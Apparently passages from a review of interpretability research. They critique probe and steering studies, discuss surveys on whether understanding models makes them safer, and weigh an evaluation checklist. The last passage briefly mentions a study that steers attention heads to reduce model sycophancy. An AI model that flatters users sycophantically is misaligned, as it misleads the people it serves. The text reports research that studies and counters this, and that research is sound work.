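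The probe may overstate the gap between what the model represents and what it does. Of the 144 urgent cases, 132 were written by a physician, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones came from real patient messages. A classifier that could only tell these two sources apart would score about 0.83. The study also chose where to steer based on what the probes and other measurements could read, without first testing which layers caused the misses. In the agent study, the belief about ambiguity was just as readable and changing it did nothing, but changing another direction flipped most decisions. Basu and colleagues therefore have good evidence against choosing where to steer by what is readable, but weaker evidence against choosing by what causes the behaviour.

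Seth and colleagues take a middle position after testing pruning, compression and fine-tuning. They treat a circuit's score as evidence about what the circuit explains, and advise developers to measure each intervention's effect directly. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey that asks whether understanding models makes them safer. They treat interpretability as one of several safety methods and warn that a partial explanation can create false confidence.

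Experiments could settle part of the dispute between the two camps. In a checklist, Orgad and colleagues ask researchers to beat prompting and ordinary fine-tuning, repeat the result with other seeds and settings, and avoid harming other abilities. By that standard, steering the agent succeeded on Qwen, while training its causal layers succeeded on one model family out of five. The checklist does not include a comparison with random locations of equal size. In the sycophancy study, that comparison showed how little of the improvement depended on choosing the right heads.
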